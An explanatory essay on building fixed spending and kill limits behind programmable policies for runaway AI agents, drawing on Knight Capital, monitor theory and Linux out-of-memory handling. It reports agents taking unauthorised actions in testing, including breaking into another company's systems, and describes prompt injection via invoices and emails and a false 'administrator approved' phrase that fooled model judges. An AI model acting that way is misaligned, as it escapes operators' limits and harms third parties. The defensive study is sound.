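# Fixed stops behind programmable policies for halting or slowing runaway AI agents

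## What a runaway agent is and what the two layers do

A runaway agent is an AI agent that keeps consuming resources or taking actions beyond what its operator intended, whatever the cause. Operators have two defences against it. A programmable policy is a set of adjustable rules or code that determines when and how to slow, restrict or stop an agent. A fixed fallback is a simple built-in stop or limit that the policy cannot switch off. It takes effect when a preset condition is met and the policy has not solved the problem.

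### The parts of an agent and one turn of its loop

An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* treats these two as the whole agent, with the harness determining which actions the agent can take. Three more parts matter to anyone who has to stop an agent. Tools are the functions that the harness can call for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let those tools into other systems. The third part is the machine that everything runs on, often with a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the model's code can run and edit files.

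Take an imaginary agent that checks a firm's supplier invoices overnight. One turn of its loop goes as follows.

1. The harness gathers the instructions, the current invoice and the history so far, and sends them to the model.
2. The model returns text, which contains either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as looking up a purchase order.
3. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions and carries it out, in the sandbox or through an outside service that requires a credential.
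4. The result comes back (the order, an error message, an empty page) and the harness adds it to the history.
5. The harness tests whether to go round again.

At step 5, the simplest harnesses check only whether the model's last output contained a tool request. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in the open-source project bisheng. Its loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, with no call limit or timeout, and every pass sent the model a longer history. Common agent frameworks offer firmer bounds, such as a maximum number of turns, a time limit or a budget, but developers leave them out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong loop.

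The growing history also makes each turn more expensive than the last. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes an example from OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks. In it, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. No single request looks expensive enough to trigger a rate limit.

### Four kinds of runaway

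People use "runaway" to mean different things. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) applies it to sessions that repeat a failed step, loop on one tool or pull in more data than the job requires. The problem in those cases is mostly cost. Security agencies worry about agents that do things nobody authorised. An operator has to be able to stop both kinds, but they leave very different traces.

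The mildest kind is a loop that only wastes money, as when the invoice agent rereads the same forty invoices and changes nothing. Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes a real case in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Before a trip abroad, he asked OpenAI's Codex app to revive an old project. The agent kept reviewing the same data on a computer at home, and OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He ended up paying just under $500.

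Nobody has measured well how common this is. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public code repositories with an automatic checker and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, but the checker finds only loops visible in the code's structure and misses agents that simply make no progress. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks, the worst of which cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so the catalogue shows that the failure recurs but doesn't give a rate. In a Cognizant survey, 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, while 32% had automatic breakers for loops and retries. Cognizant is a consultancy that sells services in this area. Exceeding expectations is also a low bar, so the 36% that reported a material effect on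 budget or operations is probably the more useful figure.

A loop is also an imperfect sign that the work is going badly. *DeLoop* (2026) compared looping with loop-free runs on the benchmark CodeGym. With the small model Qwen3-8B, looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average and failed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for loop-free runs. Across the paper's comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a wider gap, failing in 48% of looping runs and 12% of loop-free ones. About half of Gemini's looping runs still succeeded, and a stop that ended every run at its first repetition would have lost that work. Engineers call the moment a stop takes effect a trip, and a false trip is one that stops an agent doing legitimate work.

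A resource surge is a sudden jump in an agent's use of memory, processor time or calls to outside services. For example, the invoice agent might open ten years of scanned archives at once, or hand each invoice to a separate sub-agent so that all of them start drawing on resources together. Khan's catalogue has 11 entries of the sub-agent type. A loop detector may miss a surge because nothing has to repeat. A surge is also not always a fault. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' use of a computer's resources, points out that a coding agent's tool calls normally vary widely in the resources they need. A compiler may take gigabytes of memory, while reading a file takes almost none.

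Another kind of runaway agent pursues its task beyond its authority, as when the invoice agent, told to clear the backlog, pays a disputed bill. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US government agencies for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, calls serious cases "control incidents". These are significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples from the guidance, including contacting outside parties and carrying out financial transactions without authorisation. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July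 and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. These actions happened in training and evaluation, so they are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary business use, but they show that real agents do exceed their authority. This kind of runaway is hard to design a stop for because a single action can be enough to cause harm, and one such as paying the disputed bill costs only a fraction of a cent in model calls.

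In the last kind, someone hijacks the agent by planting instructions in what it reads. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details, and the model treats the line as an instruction. This is prompt injection, and it works because a model receives instructions and data as the same stream of text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it. The US guidance does not count hijacking as a control incident, because an adversary did instruct the agent. That distinction may suit incident reporting, but it is less useful to an operator who sees an agent changing bank details and has to act before anyone knows why.

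The kinds also overlap. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent using a poisoned source that answered every query with more "related topics" to look up. SC Media reported that an agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while one with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic breaker made one call, for $0.02. (Forcepoint chose both the 500-call end point and the price for the demonstration, so the ratio means little.) An attack caused the surge, but the agent was only following its instruction to investigate related items. A stop can respond only to what it measures, and calls and dollars are much easier to measure than causes.

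### The two layers on one agent

Suppose the invoice agent's programmable policy makes it wait a minute before the next query after three errors in a row from the purchase-order database, and double the wait after each further error. Its operator can change the threshold to five errors, exempt certain suppliers, or replace the rule with a program that reads the whole history and assesses whether the agent is making progress. The agent also has a fixed fallback, a $20 nightly limit on model calls. Once spending reaches $20, the next call fails, and no command in the policy can raise the limit.

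One night the database goes down and returns errors. The rule slows the agent, the database recovers, and the run never reaches the $20 ceiling. Another night the database returns empty pages with no error message. The rule has no errors to count, so the agent keeps querying until the ceiling ends the run. At the end of the financial year there are five times as many invoices as usual, all legitimate, and the ceiling ends that run too, which is a false trip. On the night of the disputed payment, neither layer acts.

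*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent always finished when it used Claude Opus 4.6, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it sometimes kept calling tools to no purpose until it ran out of room for more history. The harness therefore sends the model warnings once it has used 65% of its budget, and forces an answer when the budget runs out. With these measures, every run on 217 questions prone to looping ended in an answer, and average use fell from 47,500 to 42,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). A warning helps only if the model changes its behavior in response, while the forced answer does not depend on that. Both mechanisms are part of the same harness, though, so a fault in the harness could disable both.

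### Throttling, freezing, killing and cutting off

Throttling an agent slows it. Freezing suspends it but keeps its state (its memory, history and half-finished work) so that it can resume. Killing ends it and loses that state. Linux can do all three to a whole group of processes at once, and *AgentCgroup* describes the controls. One puts pressure on a group's memory past a soft limit, another halts every process in the group until somebody releases it, and a third terminates them all.

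Each of these acts on the running program. Revoking credentials instead makes the systems that the agent uses reject its later requests. Cutting the network stops traffic to and from the agent's machine.

| Action | Effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent works more slowly | The agent's access, and whatever it was doing wrong |
| Freeze | The agent halts and can resume | Valid credentials; requests already sent to outside services |
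| Kill | The agent ends and its state is gone | Valid credentials; requests already sent; any mechanism that restarts the agent |
| Revoke credentials | Other systems refuse the agent | The running program, and its spending if it still has access to the model |
| Cut the network | Nothing passes in or out of the machine | Local processes; credentials that someone has copied elsewhere |

Commercial terms blur these distinctions. The "hard stop" in TechTarget's guide to AI kill switches both terminates the agent's containers and revokes its keys. The product described in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* ends the agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network, and all three steps are called a kill switch. Buyers should ask which of these steps a product performs.

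A kill command has to specify what it ends. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the harness, the sandbox and the session log separate, so that any one can fail without taking down the others. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a failed tool call and the model can request a new sandbox. If the harness dies, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. This design is good for reliability, but it also means that ending one process may stop nothing. The service also keeps access tokens in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach, because an attacker who obtained them could start new sessions, and killing the original agent would not stop those sessions.

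### Three senses of "fixed"

People who call a limit fixed may mean that its condition is preset, that its mechanism is simple, or that nobody can override it while the agent is running. A limit can have one of these properties and lack another.

Albergotti's account held prepaid credit, which provided a simple preset stop: the agent would halt when the credit ran out. But he had allowed unlimited automatic top-ups, so each time the credit was about to run out, a $5 payment kept the agent running. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security specialist recommends credentials that expire after a set time, as "a kind of ticking clock". These would have the same weakness if the harness could renew them on its own.

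Khan tested a four-line spending counter in Python. With a single agent, it kept spending under the cap in all 30 runs, as did Khan's own 1,180-line library. The counter is preset and simple, but it runs in the operator's own code, where other code can bypass it. Simplicity did not guarantee correctness either, because spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs when several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time and the code did not make them take turns. A counter with a proper lock kept spending under the cap every time.

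Limits on the provider's side have roughly the opposite properties. Amazon's Bedrock service can withdraw access when a session's spending reaches a threshold, and Khan rates this as stronger, within its scope, than anything the customer's own code can do. It is not simple, because it depends on a large provider's metering working properly. The agent cannot override the limit, but the account owner can presumably still raise the threshold. A manual stop button may be simple and final, but it has no preset condition, so a person has to notice the problem and press it.

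A fixed fallback, as defined above, has a preset condition, a simple mechanism and protection from the policy. Whether a human may lift it during a run is a separate decision.

A designer has to decide whether to include this second layer and work out what an operator could trust it to do. The three options are a programmable policy alone, a fixed limit alone, and a programmable policy with a fixed fallback.

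## Whether to keep a fixed stop behind the policy

An agent that can spend money or change outside systems should usually have both a programmable policy and a fixed stop behind it. The policy handles ordinary problems and interrupts less work than a fixed stop would, while the fixed stop limits the loss when the policy fails. There are serious objections to adding the fixed stop, and some affect how an operator should build it.

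### How a policy fails

The invoice agent's policy can fail in several ways. The rule can be wrong, as on the night when it counted error messages but the database returned empty pages instead. The program that assesses progress can hang while waiting for a reply, and a carelessly written harness will continue without its assessment. An operator can mistype the error threshold as 50 instead of 5. An agent with write access to its own configuration file can change the threshold, perhaps on a hijacker's instructions. These failures may produce no warning, because a policy that has stopped working looks much like one that has had no reason to act.

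Waiting for the trouble to pass may not help either. Brooker (2021) describes overloaded systems in which queues grow until clients give up before their answers arrive. Such a system keeps working at full speed on abandoned requests, and it can stay in that state indefinitely unless something outside intervenes. Agents that keep retrying could keep a database in this state, and a policy running on the same overloaded machine may respond too slowly to end it.

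Another argument is that engineers can check a small mechanism more fully than a large one. Ray (2026) makes this precise in *What Can Be Enforced?*. The simplest question about a set of rules is whether they can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set once the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. An algorithm exists, under some further restrictions, if the counters only go up and the rules compare each counter only with a fixed number. Spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access" fit within those limits.

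This result covers the rules but not bugs in the code that applies them. But a reviewer checking the code for a $20 ceiling has only a few cases to work through, such as a call that would cross the limit or two calls that arrive together. Nobody could work through every case for a program that reads an agent's whole history and assesses its progress.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because an automated system kept sending orders and no limit stopped it. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

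The system, called SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent it to the market as one or more "child" orders. One of its older functions, Power Peg, had a simple stop that counted the shares traded and prevented further child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

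In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function, Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that flag, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it from sending child orders. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unintended positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

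Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them could stop the orders:

- An internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the opening.
- The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, with no link to the system that sent orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about one second.
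- The main risk monitor depended on a person watching it. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect it. An automatic limit on outgoing orders would not have required anyone to understand the fault first.

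Knight knew how to build such a limit, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. The SEC's market access rule also required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital thresholds. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013).

SMARS was a conventional program rather than an AI agent, but like a runaway agent, it acted faster than people could diagnose the fault. A hard limit would have reduced the loss but not prevented the error. The $2 million figure might have been too tight for a firm that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares.

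The case also supports the other side of the argument. Power Peg's share count was itself a simple built-in stop. A code change disabled it seven years before Knight needed it, and nobody noticed because Power Peg was not running.

### Stops that rarely run

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses a related kind of backup mechanism. Backup code runs only when something else has broken, and those conditions are hard to reproduce in a test. Its bugs can therefore go unnoticed for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. Running it can also add load to a system that is already in trouble.

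Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds for every product, and each web server kept a cache of them because the database could not handle the traffic. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for some months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback to the database, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

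Part of this objection does not apply to a fixed stop. Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different mechanism that achieves the same result, whereas a fixed stop ends the attempt. When the invoice agent reaches its $20 ceiling, the remaining invoices wait until morning, and no second system tries to process them. This is closer to the article's advice for a program that runs out of memory, which is to let it crash rather than switch to a rarely used alternative.

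A stop that hands the unfinished invoices to a cheaper model or an old script is a fallback in Gabrielson's sense, and all of his objections apply to it. A stop can also add load indirectly. If 500 agents reach a shared daily limit and all restart when it resets at midnight, they will all send requests to the same database at once. Stopped agents should stay stopped until someone releases them, or should at least restart at different times.

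The objection about testing applies fully to a fixed stop, as Power Peg's missing share count shows. AWS recommends exercising an essential fallback in production as often as possible, ideally by running it continuously alongside the main code. Applying this advice literally to a fixed stop would mean killing healthy agents at random, which few operators would accept for agents that cannot resume.

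Cheaper tests can check most of the same things. An operator can end every finished run with the same kill mechanism that the fallback uses. This tests the mechanism every night and makes any failure visible, but it doesn't test the condition that triggers it. To test the trigger, the operator can run a dummy agent that loops on purpose under a ten-cent ceiling, and check in the morning that it has stopped. Neither test would reveal that someone had set the real agent's ceiling to $2,000 instead of $20, so the operator needs to check that setting separately. How often to run these tests depends on how often the operator can tolerate a failure.

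Gabrielson also argues that engineering time is usually better spent on the main code. This is a strong argument against an elaborate fallback, and a fallback that needs its own development team has probably lost the advantage that justified it. The argument is weaker against a small fallback, such as Khan's four-line spending counter with a lock added.

### The cost of false trips

A strict control can stop legitimate work as well as attacks, as Ray found when testing one kind of control. An agent built on a small model ran 949 test episodes without protection and 949 with a gate, a second model that judged each tool call before it ran. The gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and barely affected completion, but its reduction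 in attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant. Both gates relied on a model's judgement, so these results can't be used to predict how much legitimate work a spending ceiling would stop.

People may also respond to false trips by removing the stop. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, warns that users will bypass safety measures that make a system unusable. Koch offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible.

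A policy in front reduces the problem, because the fixed limit no longer has to catch small waste. Suppose the invoice agent costs $5 on an ordinary night and $25 at the end of the year. A fixed limit of $7 used alone would stop loops early but would also end the run on any busy night. A limit of $30 would let all the legitimate work finish, but a loop could waste $25 on each ordinary night until somebody noticed. If a policy catches most loops within a few minutes, the operator can set the limit at $30 and accept an occasional $25 loss.

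By the same figures, a fixed limit alone is enough if the agent can only read files and the operator can tolerate wasting $25 now and then. A policy alone is harder to justify. The strongest case is an agent whose sudden halt would do more harm than letting it run on, such as one halfway through moving a live database. Even then, the operator can usually design a fixed response that is gentler than a kill, as control engineers do in the Simplex design, where a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

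### Backstops and careless policies

People who know that a limit will catch their mistakes may take less care over the policy. There is little direct evidence of this for AI agents, and the Knight case is only suggestive. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS. When it assessed its compliance with the market access rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC order does not establish that the earlier controls made anyone complacent, but they may have made the gap easier to miss.

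The best remedy is to treat every trip of the fixed stop as a failure that someone has to explain. Amazon does something similar with retries. It measures how often its services retry and alerts its engineers when the rate is high, so that a mechanism for occasional errors does not become routine. An operator whose $30 ceiling trips every week should find out whether the policy or the ceiling is wrong.

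It also helps to tell policy writers what the fixed stop does not cover. For example, a ceiling on model calls does not protect against a careless payment rule.

### What a stop can enforce

A mechanism that can only halt a program cannot enforce some rules. Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

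The formal definition is that every run that breaks the rule has a finite opening part after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. If P is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run x outside P there is some step n such that the first n steps of x, followed by any continuation y, form a run outside P. The restriction exists because a monitor sees only the steps so far. It cannot know what the program would have done later, so it can act only on a violation that is already certain.

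"The agent never transfers more than $5,000 to one supplier in a day" is a safety property. The monitor adds up the transfers and stops the agent before the one that would cross the limit. The rule "Every supplier who asks a question gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an unanswered question could still be answered at the next step. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken, and stopping the agent would only guarantee that the question is never answered.

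A deadline such as "every supplier gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the agent has broken it. But a stop cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. Schneider points out that this problem disappears if the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds. An operator can therefore catch loops that make no progress with a rule such as "the agent never takes more than 50 steps without finishing an invoice".

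Schneider's analysis also supports having two layers. Two halting monitors watching the same program together forbid everything that either forbids. Adding a fixed stop never lets through an action that the policy would have blocked, though each layer adds its own false trips. This assumes that the monitor can halt the program, that the program cannot alter the monitor, and that mediation is complete, meaning every action with an outside effect passes through a point where the monitor can refuse it. If an agent can send email through both a tool and a script in its sandbox, a monitor that watches only the tool cannot block email sent by the script.

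### Rules that need editing

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors called edit automata, which can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert actions of their own. In one example, customers at a market take apples and pay for them. If a customer takes apples before paying, the monitor holds that action back until the payment arrives and then releases both. If the payment does not come, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

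For the invoice agent, a rule of this kind is "every payment has a matching entry in the ledger". An editing monitor holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then sends both. If the payment comes first, a monitor that can only halt must either let it through, in which case the entry may never follow, or stop the agent, which may interrupt a run that was about to comply. The operator can often avoid this problem by tightening the rule to "no payment without an earlier ledger entry", which is a safety property, but the agent then has to write the entry before it pays.

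Holding actions back also has limited use for agents. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit actions, when it must pass on each legitimate action before the program takes its next one and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor usually has to pass actions on this way when the program needs the result of one action to choose the next. Most agents work like this because the harness returns each tool's result to the model. A payment tool could reply "queued" and let the agent continue, but a database query has to return the data the agent asked for.

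Editing therefore belongs in the policy. If a fixed stop handled the editing and failed after releasing the payment but before releasing the entry, the firm's ledger would not match its bank account.

### Which results survive for agents

The earlier theory assumed a more orderly world than the one agents work in. Ray identifies four of its assumptions that may not hold for agents and works out what can still be guaranteed without each one. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes transfers.

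| What is different about agents | Example | What survives in Ray's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A fallible judge applies the rule | A model decides whether an email contains personal data | A trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, with at best a statistical guarantee |
| Effects are irreversible | Nobody can recall a transfer once it goes out | Safety properties, if the gate decides before each action |
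| Actions carry unbounded data | Any number of recipients and amounts | Caps, quotas and revocation rules, which an algorithm can still analyse |
| Outside content steers the agent or misleads the judge | An email contains a false claim of approval | The statistical guarantee, but only if someone has verified a limit on how far an attack can raise the miss rate |

The central theorem covers gates that get reliable answers to factual questions, such as how much the agent has already transferred today. Such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track, leaving aside rules that no run could satisfy. Ray's gate is less disruptive than Schneider's monitor because it blocks single actions and lets the agent continue, but it cannot enforce a wider class of rules. It is also strictly weaker than an edit automaton, because it cannot hold a payment back and release it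 later.

The guarantees become much weaker when a model has to judge the facts. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the calibration method set every judge to block everything. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. When Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. The instructions lacked the context of a real task, so judges might do better or worse in actual use. Even so, an operator should not treat a model's verdict as a fixed limit.

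Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate. 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Logs from an unprotected agent are not enough to predict how a gate will perform, so operators should test with the gate switched on.

A false claim of approval in an email does not affect a counter that reads the amount from the transfer request itself. This suggests that the fixed stop should enforce rules about facts in the request, such as the amount, the recipient or the number of calls, while the policy should handle rules that need judgement. Koch makes a similar distinction for a purchasing agent. Software can check a list of approved vendors before each order, but "supplier ranking should remain fair" is too open-ended for an automatic check and needs human review.

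Whether a gate could reliably have stopped the invoice agent from paying the disputed bill depends on where the dispute was recorded. If the accounts system has a field that marks bills as disputed, a gate can enforce "never pay a disputed bill" as reliably as it enforces a spending cap. If the dispute exists only in an email thread, a model has to find and interpret it, and will sometimes get it wrong.

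## How Linux passes control from a policy to a built-in killer

The Linux kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processors, has long had a fixed stop for runaway memory use. Since 2023, its developers have publicly debated how to put a programmable policy in front of that stop. They have also discussed how to determine that the policy has failed and the fixed stop should take over, a problem that every two-layer design has.

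### What happens when memory runs out

Linux lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, because most programs never use all they reserve. *Leading items* (2025), a weekly edition of the Linux news site LWN, compares this to an airline overbooking a flight. Occasionally too many programs use their full reservation, and the kernel cannot supply the memory it promised. It then runs the out-of-memory killer, or OOM killer, which ends processes until enough memory is free. The kernel also runs the OOM killer within a control group, a set of processes with shared limits, when the group needs more memory than its limit allows.

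*Out-of-memory victim selection with BPF* (Corbet, 2023) describes the simple calculation that the killer uses to choose its victim. The killer skips processes that it must not kill and scores each of the others by the memory it uses, adjusted by a value that the operator can set for each process. It then kills the process with the highest score.

Suppose a machine with 16 GB of memory runs a database that uses 9 GB and the invoice agent's sandbox, which normally uses 1 GB. The agent opens ten years of scanned archives, and the sandbox grows to 6 GB. Other programs also use some memory, so the machine runs out. The killer ends the database because it is the largest process, even though the agent caused the shortage. The operator can avoid this by lowering the database's score, or by putting the agent in a control group with a 4 GB limit, so that the agent runs out first and only its own processes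 can be killed.

The killer has a preset condition and a simple mechanism, and it reliably does something about the shortage, but its choice of victim is crude. According to a comment at the top of its source code, van Riel and Rientjes's *linux/mm/oom_kill.c*, a well-configured machine won't run it often. But the same code runs on a very large number of machines, unlike Knight Capital's share count, so somebody is likely to come across a bug. A firm that writes a fixed stop for its own agents has to find the bugs through testing.

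### Daemons in front of the killer

The kernel's killer can also act too late. A machine short of memory may spend so much time moving data in and out of memory that it becomes almost unusable long before a request for memory fails. Killing processes earlier avoids this but sometimes destroys work that would have finished.

Several groups of developers therefore wrote daemons, which are background programs, to act sooner than the kernel and choose better which processes to kill. *Leading items* names oomd, systemd-oomd and Android's lmkd. A daemon can watch pressure stall information, a kernel measurement of how much a memory shortage is slowing programs down. It can also use facts about the machine that the kernel's calculation leaves out, such as which jobs are easy to restart.

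Gushchin (2026), in *mm: BPF OOM*, writes that the daemon was supposed to handle most memory shortages, with the kernel's killer remaining as a last resort so that the system would never lock up. Gushchin gives no count of how often each layer acts in practice.

The daemons have weaknesses that also apply to an agent's policy. A daemon reacts more slowly than the kernel and has less information about the system. It may also need memory when none is left. Operators have to deploy, update and monitor it separately, and collect logs from two killers.

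But the arrangement's great strength is that the kernel's killer does not depend on the daemon. If the daemon crashes, hangs or its policy works badly, memory eventually runs out and the killer acts, without anyone having to detect that the daemon failed.

### Moving the policy into the kernel

BPF is a way to load a small program into a running kernel. Before the program runs, the kernel's verifier checks it and rejects it if, for example, it could loop forever or read memory outside permitted areas. A policy written this way can act faster than a daemon and access more information about the system, and operators don't have to keep a separate program running.

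Chuyi Zhou made an early proposal of this kind in 2023. As Corbet describes it, the kernel would still go through the processes one at a time, but a BPF program could replace the score for each. The program could select a process, skip it, or leave the decision to the normal calculation. It could also abort the search without choosing a victim, which would prevent the built-in killer from acting at all.

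Using both the BPF program and the kernel's normal scoring in one search caused another problem. When the BPF program selected a process, the kernel recorded the choice without a matching score. If the program then left a later process to the normal calculation, the kernel compared that process's score with one unrelated to the current choice, and could replace the choice for no good reason. This is a reason to hand over the whole decision at one clear point rather than let a policy and a fallback share it.

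Roman Gushchin argued for a more general approach in 2023 and proposed one in 2025. In his design, a BPF program called a handler runs once for each memory shortage and can free memory in any way the kernel permits. It might kill a process or a whole control group, or delete temporary files held in memory. Gushchin's *mm: introduce BPF OOM struct ops*, the central patch of version three (January 2026), describes how the design works.

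1. The machine or a control group runs out of memory. The kernel first applies certain fixed settings, such as an administrator's instruction to halt the whole system.
2. The kernel looks for a handler attached to the affected control group. Each group can have one. For a shortage across the whole machine, it goes straight to the root, the group that contains all the others.
3. The kernel clears a flag named "bpf_memory_freed" and runs the handler.
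4. If the handler releases memory through one of the kernel functions provided for this, that function sets the flag. The handler can read the flag but cannot change it.
5. The handler returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
6. If the handler returned 1 and the flag is set, the kernel treats the shortage as handled. Otherwise it moves up to the parent group and repeats steps 3 to 5 with the next handler it finds.
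7. If no handler up to the root has met both conditions, the built-in killer runs.

The order of the handlers changed during review. In the first version, *mm: introduce bpf struct ops for OOM handling* (Gushchin, 2025), the kernel ran them in the order they were loaded. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi pointed out that this order could be unpredictable, and Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, wanted handlers tied to containers from the start. The revised order, which starts with the handler nearest to the shortage, solves both problems. A firm could order agent policies the same way, running a team's rule first, then the department's, and the fixed stop last.

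### A handler that falsely reports success

Suppose the invoice agent's control group has a buggy handler. The handler searches for a process named "archive-reader", finds none because somebody has renamed the process, and returns 1 anyway. The agent's group belongs to a larger group for all agents, which has its own handler. The root group has no handler.

| Step | What happens | Returned value | Flag | Result |
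|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice agent's group reaches its 4 GB limit | – | – | The kernel looks for a handler |
| 2 | The agent's handler kills nothing | 1 | Not set | The kernel moves up to the parent group |
| 3 | The parent's handler finds no process it may kill | 0 | Not set | The kernel moves up to the root |
| 4 | The root has no handler | – | – | The built-in killer ends the highest-scoring process in the agent's group |

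Without the flag, the kernel would accept the result at step 2 and try again to supply the memory. It would run short again and call the same faulty handler, which would again return 1, so the built-in killer might never run. Gushchin's first version describes the flag as a safety mechanism against a program that reports progress without releasing memory.

The operator might still not learn about the bug, because in the third version the kernel clears the handler's name once the handler returns, and the log entry for the kill at step 4 would look like any other. Josh Don, another developer in the review, suggested that the kernel report false claims of success. An agent's operator needs the same kind of record to explain why the fixed stop tripped.

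### What the flag does not prove

*Leading items* reported that under Gushchin's proposal the kernel makes sure memory was really freed, but the third version describes a weaker check. Gushchin's *mm: introduce bpf_oom_kill_process() bpf kfunc* adds the function that handlers use to kill a process, and this function sets a flag when it succeeds. The flag therefore appears to record a successful kill rather than a measured amount of memory.

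After a successful kill, memory becomes available only when the process exits or a kernel routine called the OOM reaper recovers it. Michal Hocko, a SUSE developer who reviewed the patches, noted that the reaper is certain to make progress but on no fixed schedule, since several victims may be waiting. *mm/oom_kill: Introduce thaw_oom_process() for thawing OOM victims* (zhongjinji, 2025) describes a fault that occurred when the killer chose a frozen process. The kernel thawed only one of its threads, so the process could not finish exiting. Anyone who plans to freeze an agent before killing it should test that sequence.

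The flag also doesn't show how much memory the handler freed. A handler sets it whether it kills a 2 MB helper process or a 6 GB sandbox. A poor handler could kill one small process after another, setting the flag each time, while the shortage continues. Gushchin accepts this kind of failure. In the discussion of the third version, he wrote that a bad policy might kill too many tasks but "won't crash or deadlock the system".

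The opposite error can also occur, when a handler solves the problem but leaves the flag unset. Bobrowski (2026), in a reply to the second version, gave the example of a handler that raises the group's memory limit. This ends the shortage without freeing any memory, so the kernel would continue to the next handler and perhaps kill a process unnecessarily. Gushchin agreed to add a function for raising the limit, which would presumably have to set the flag too.

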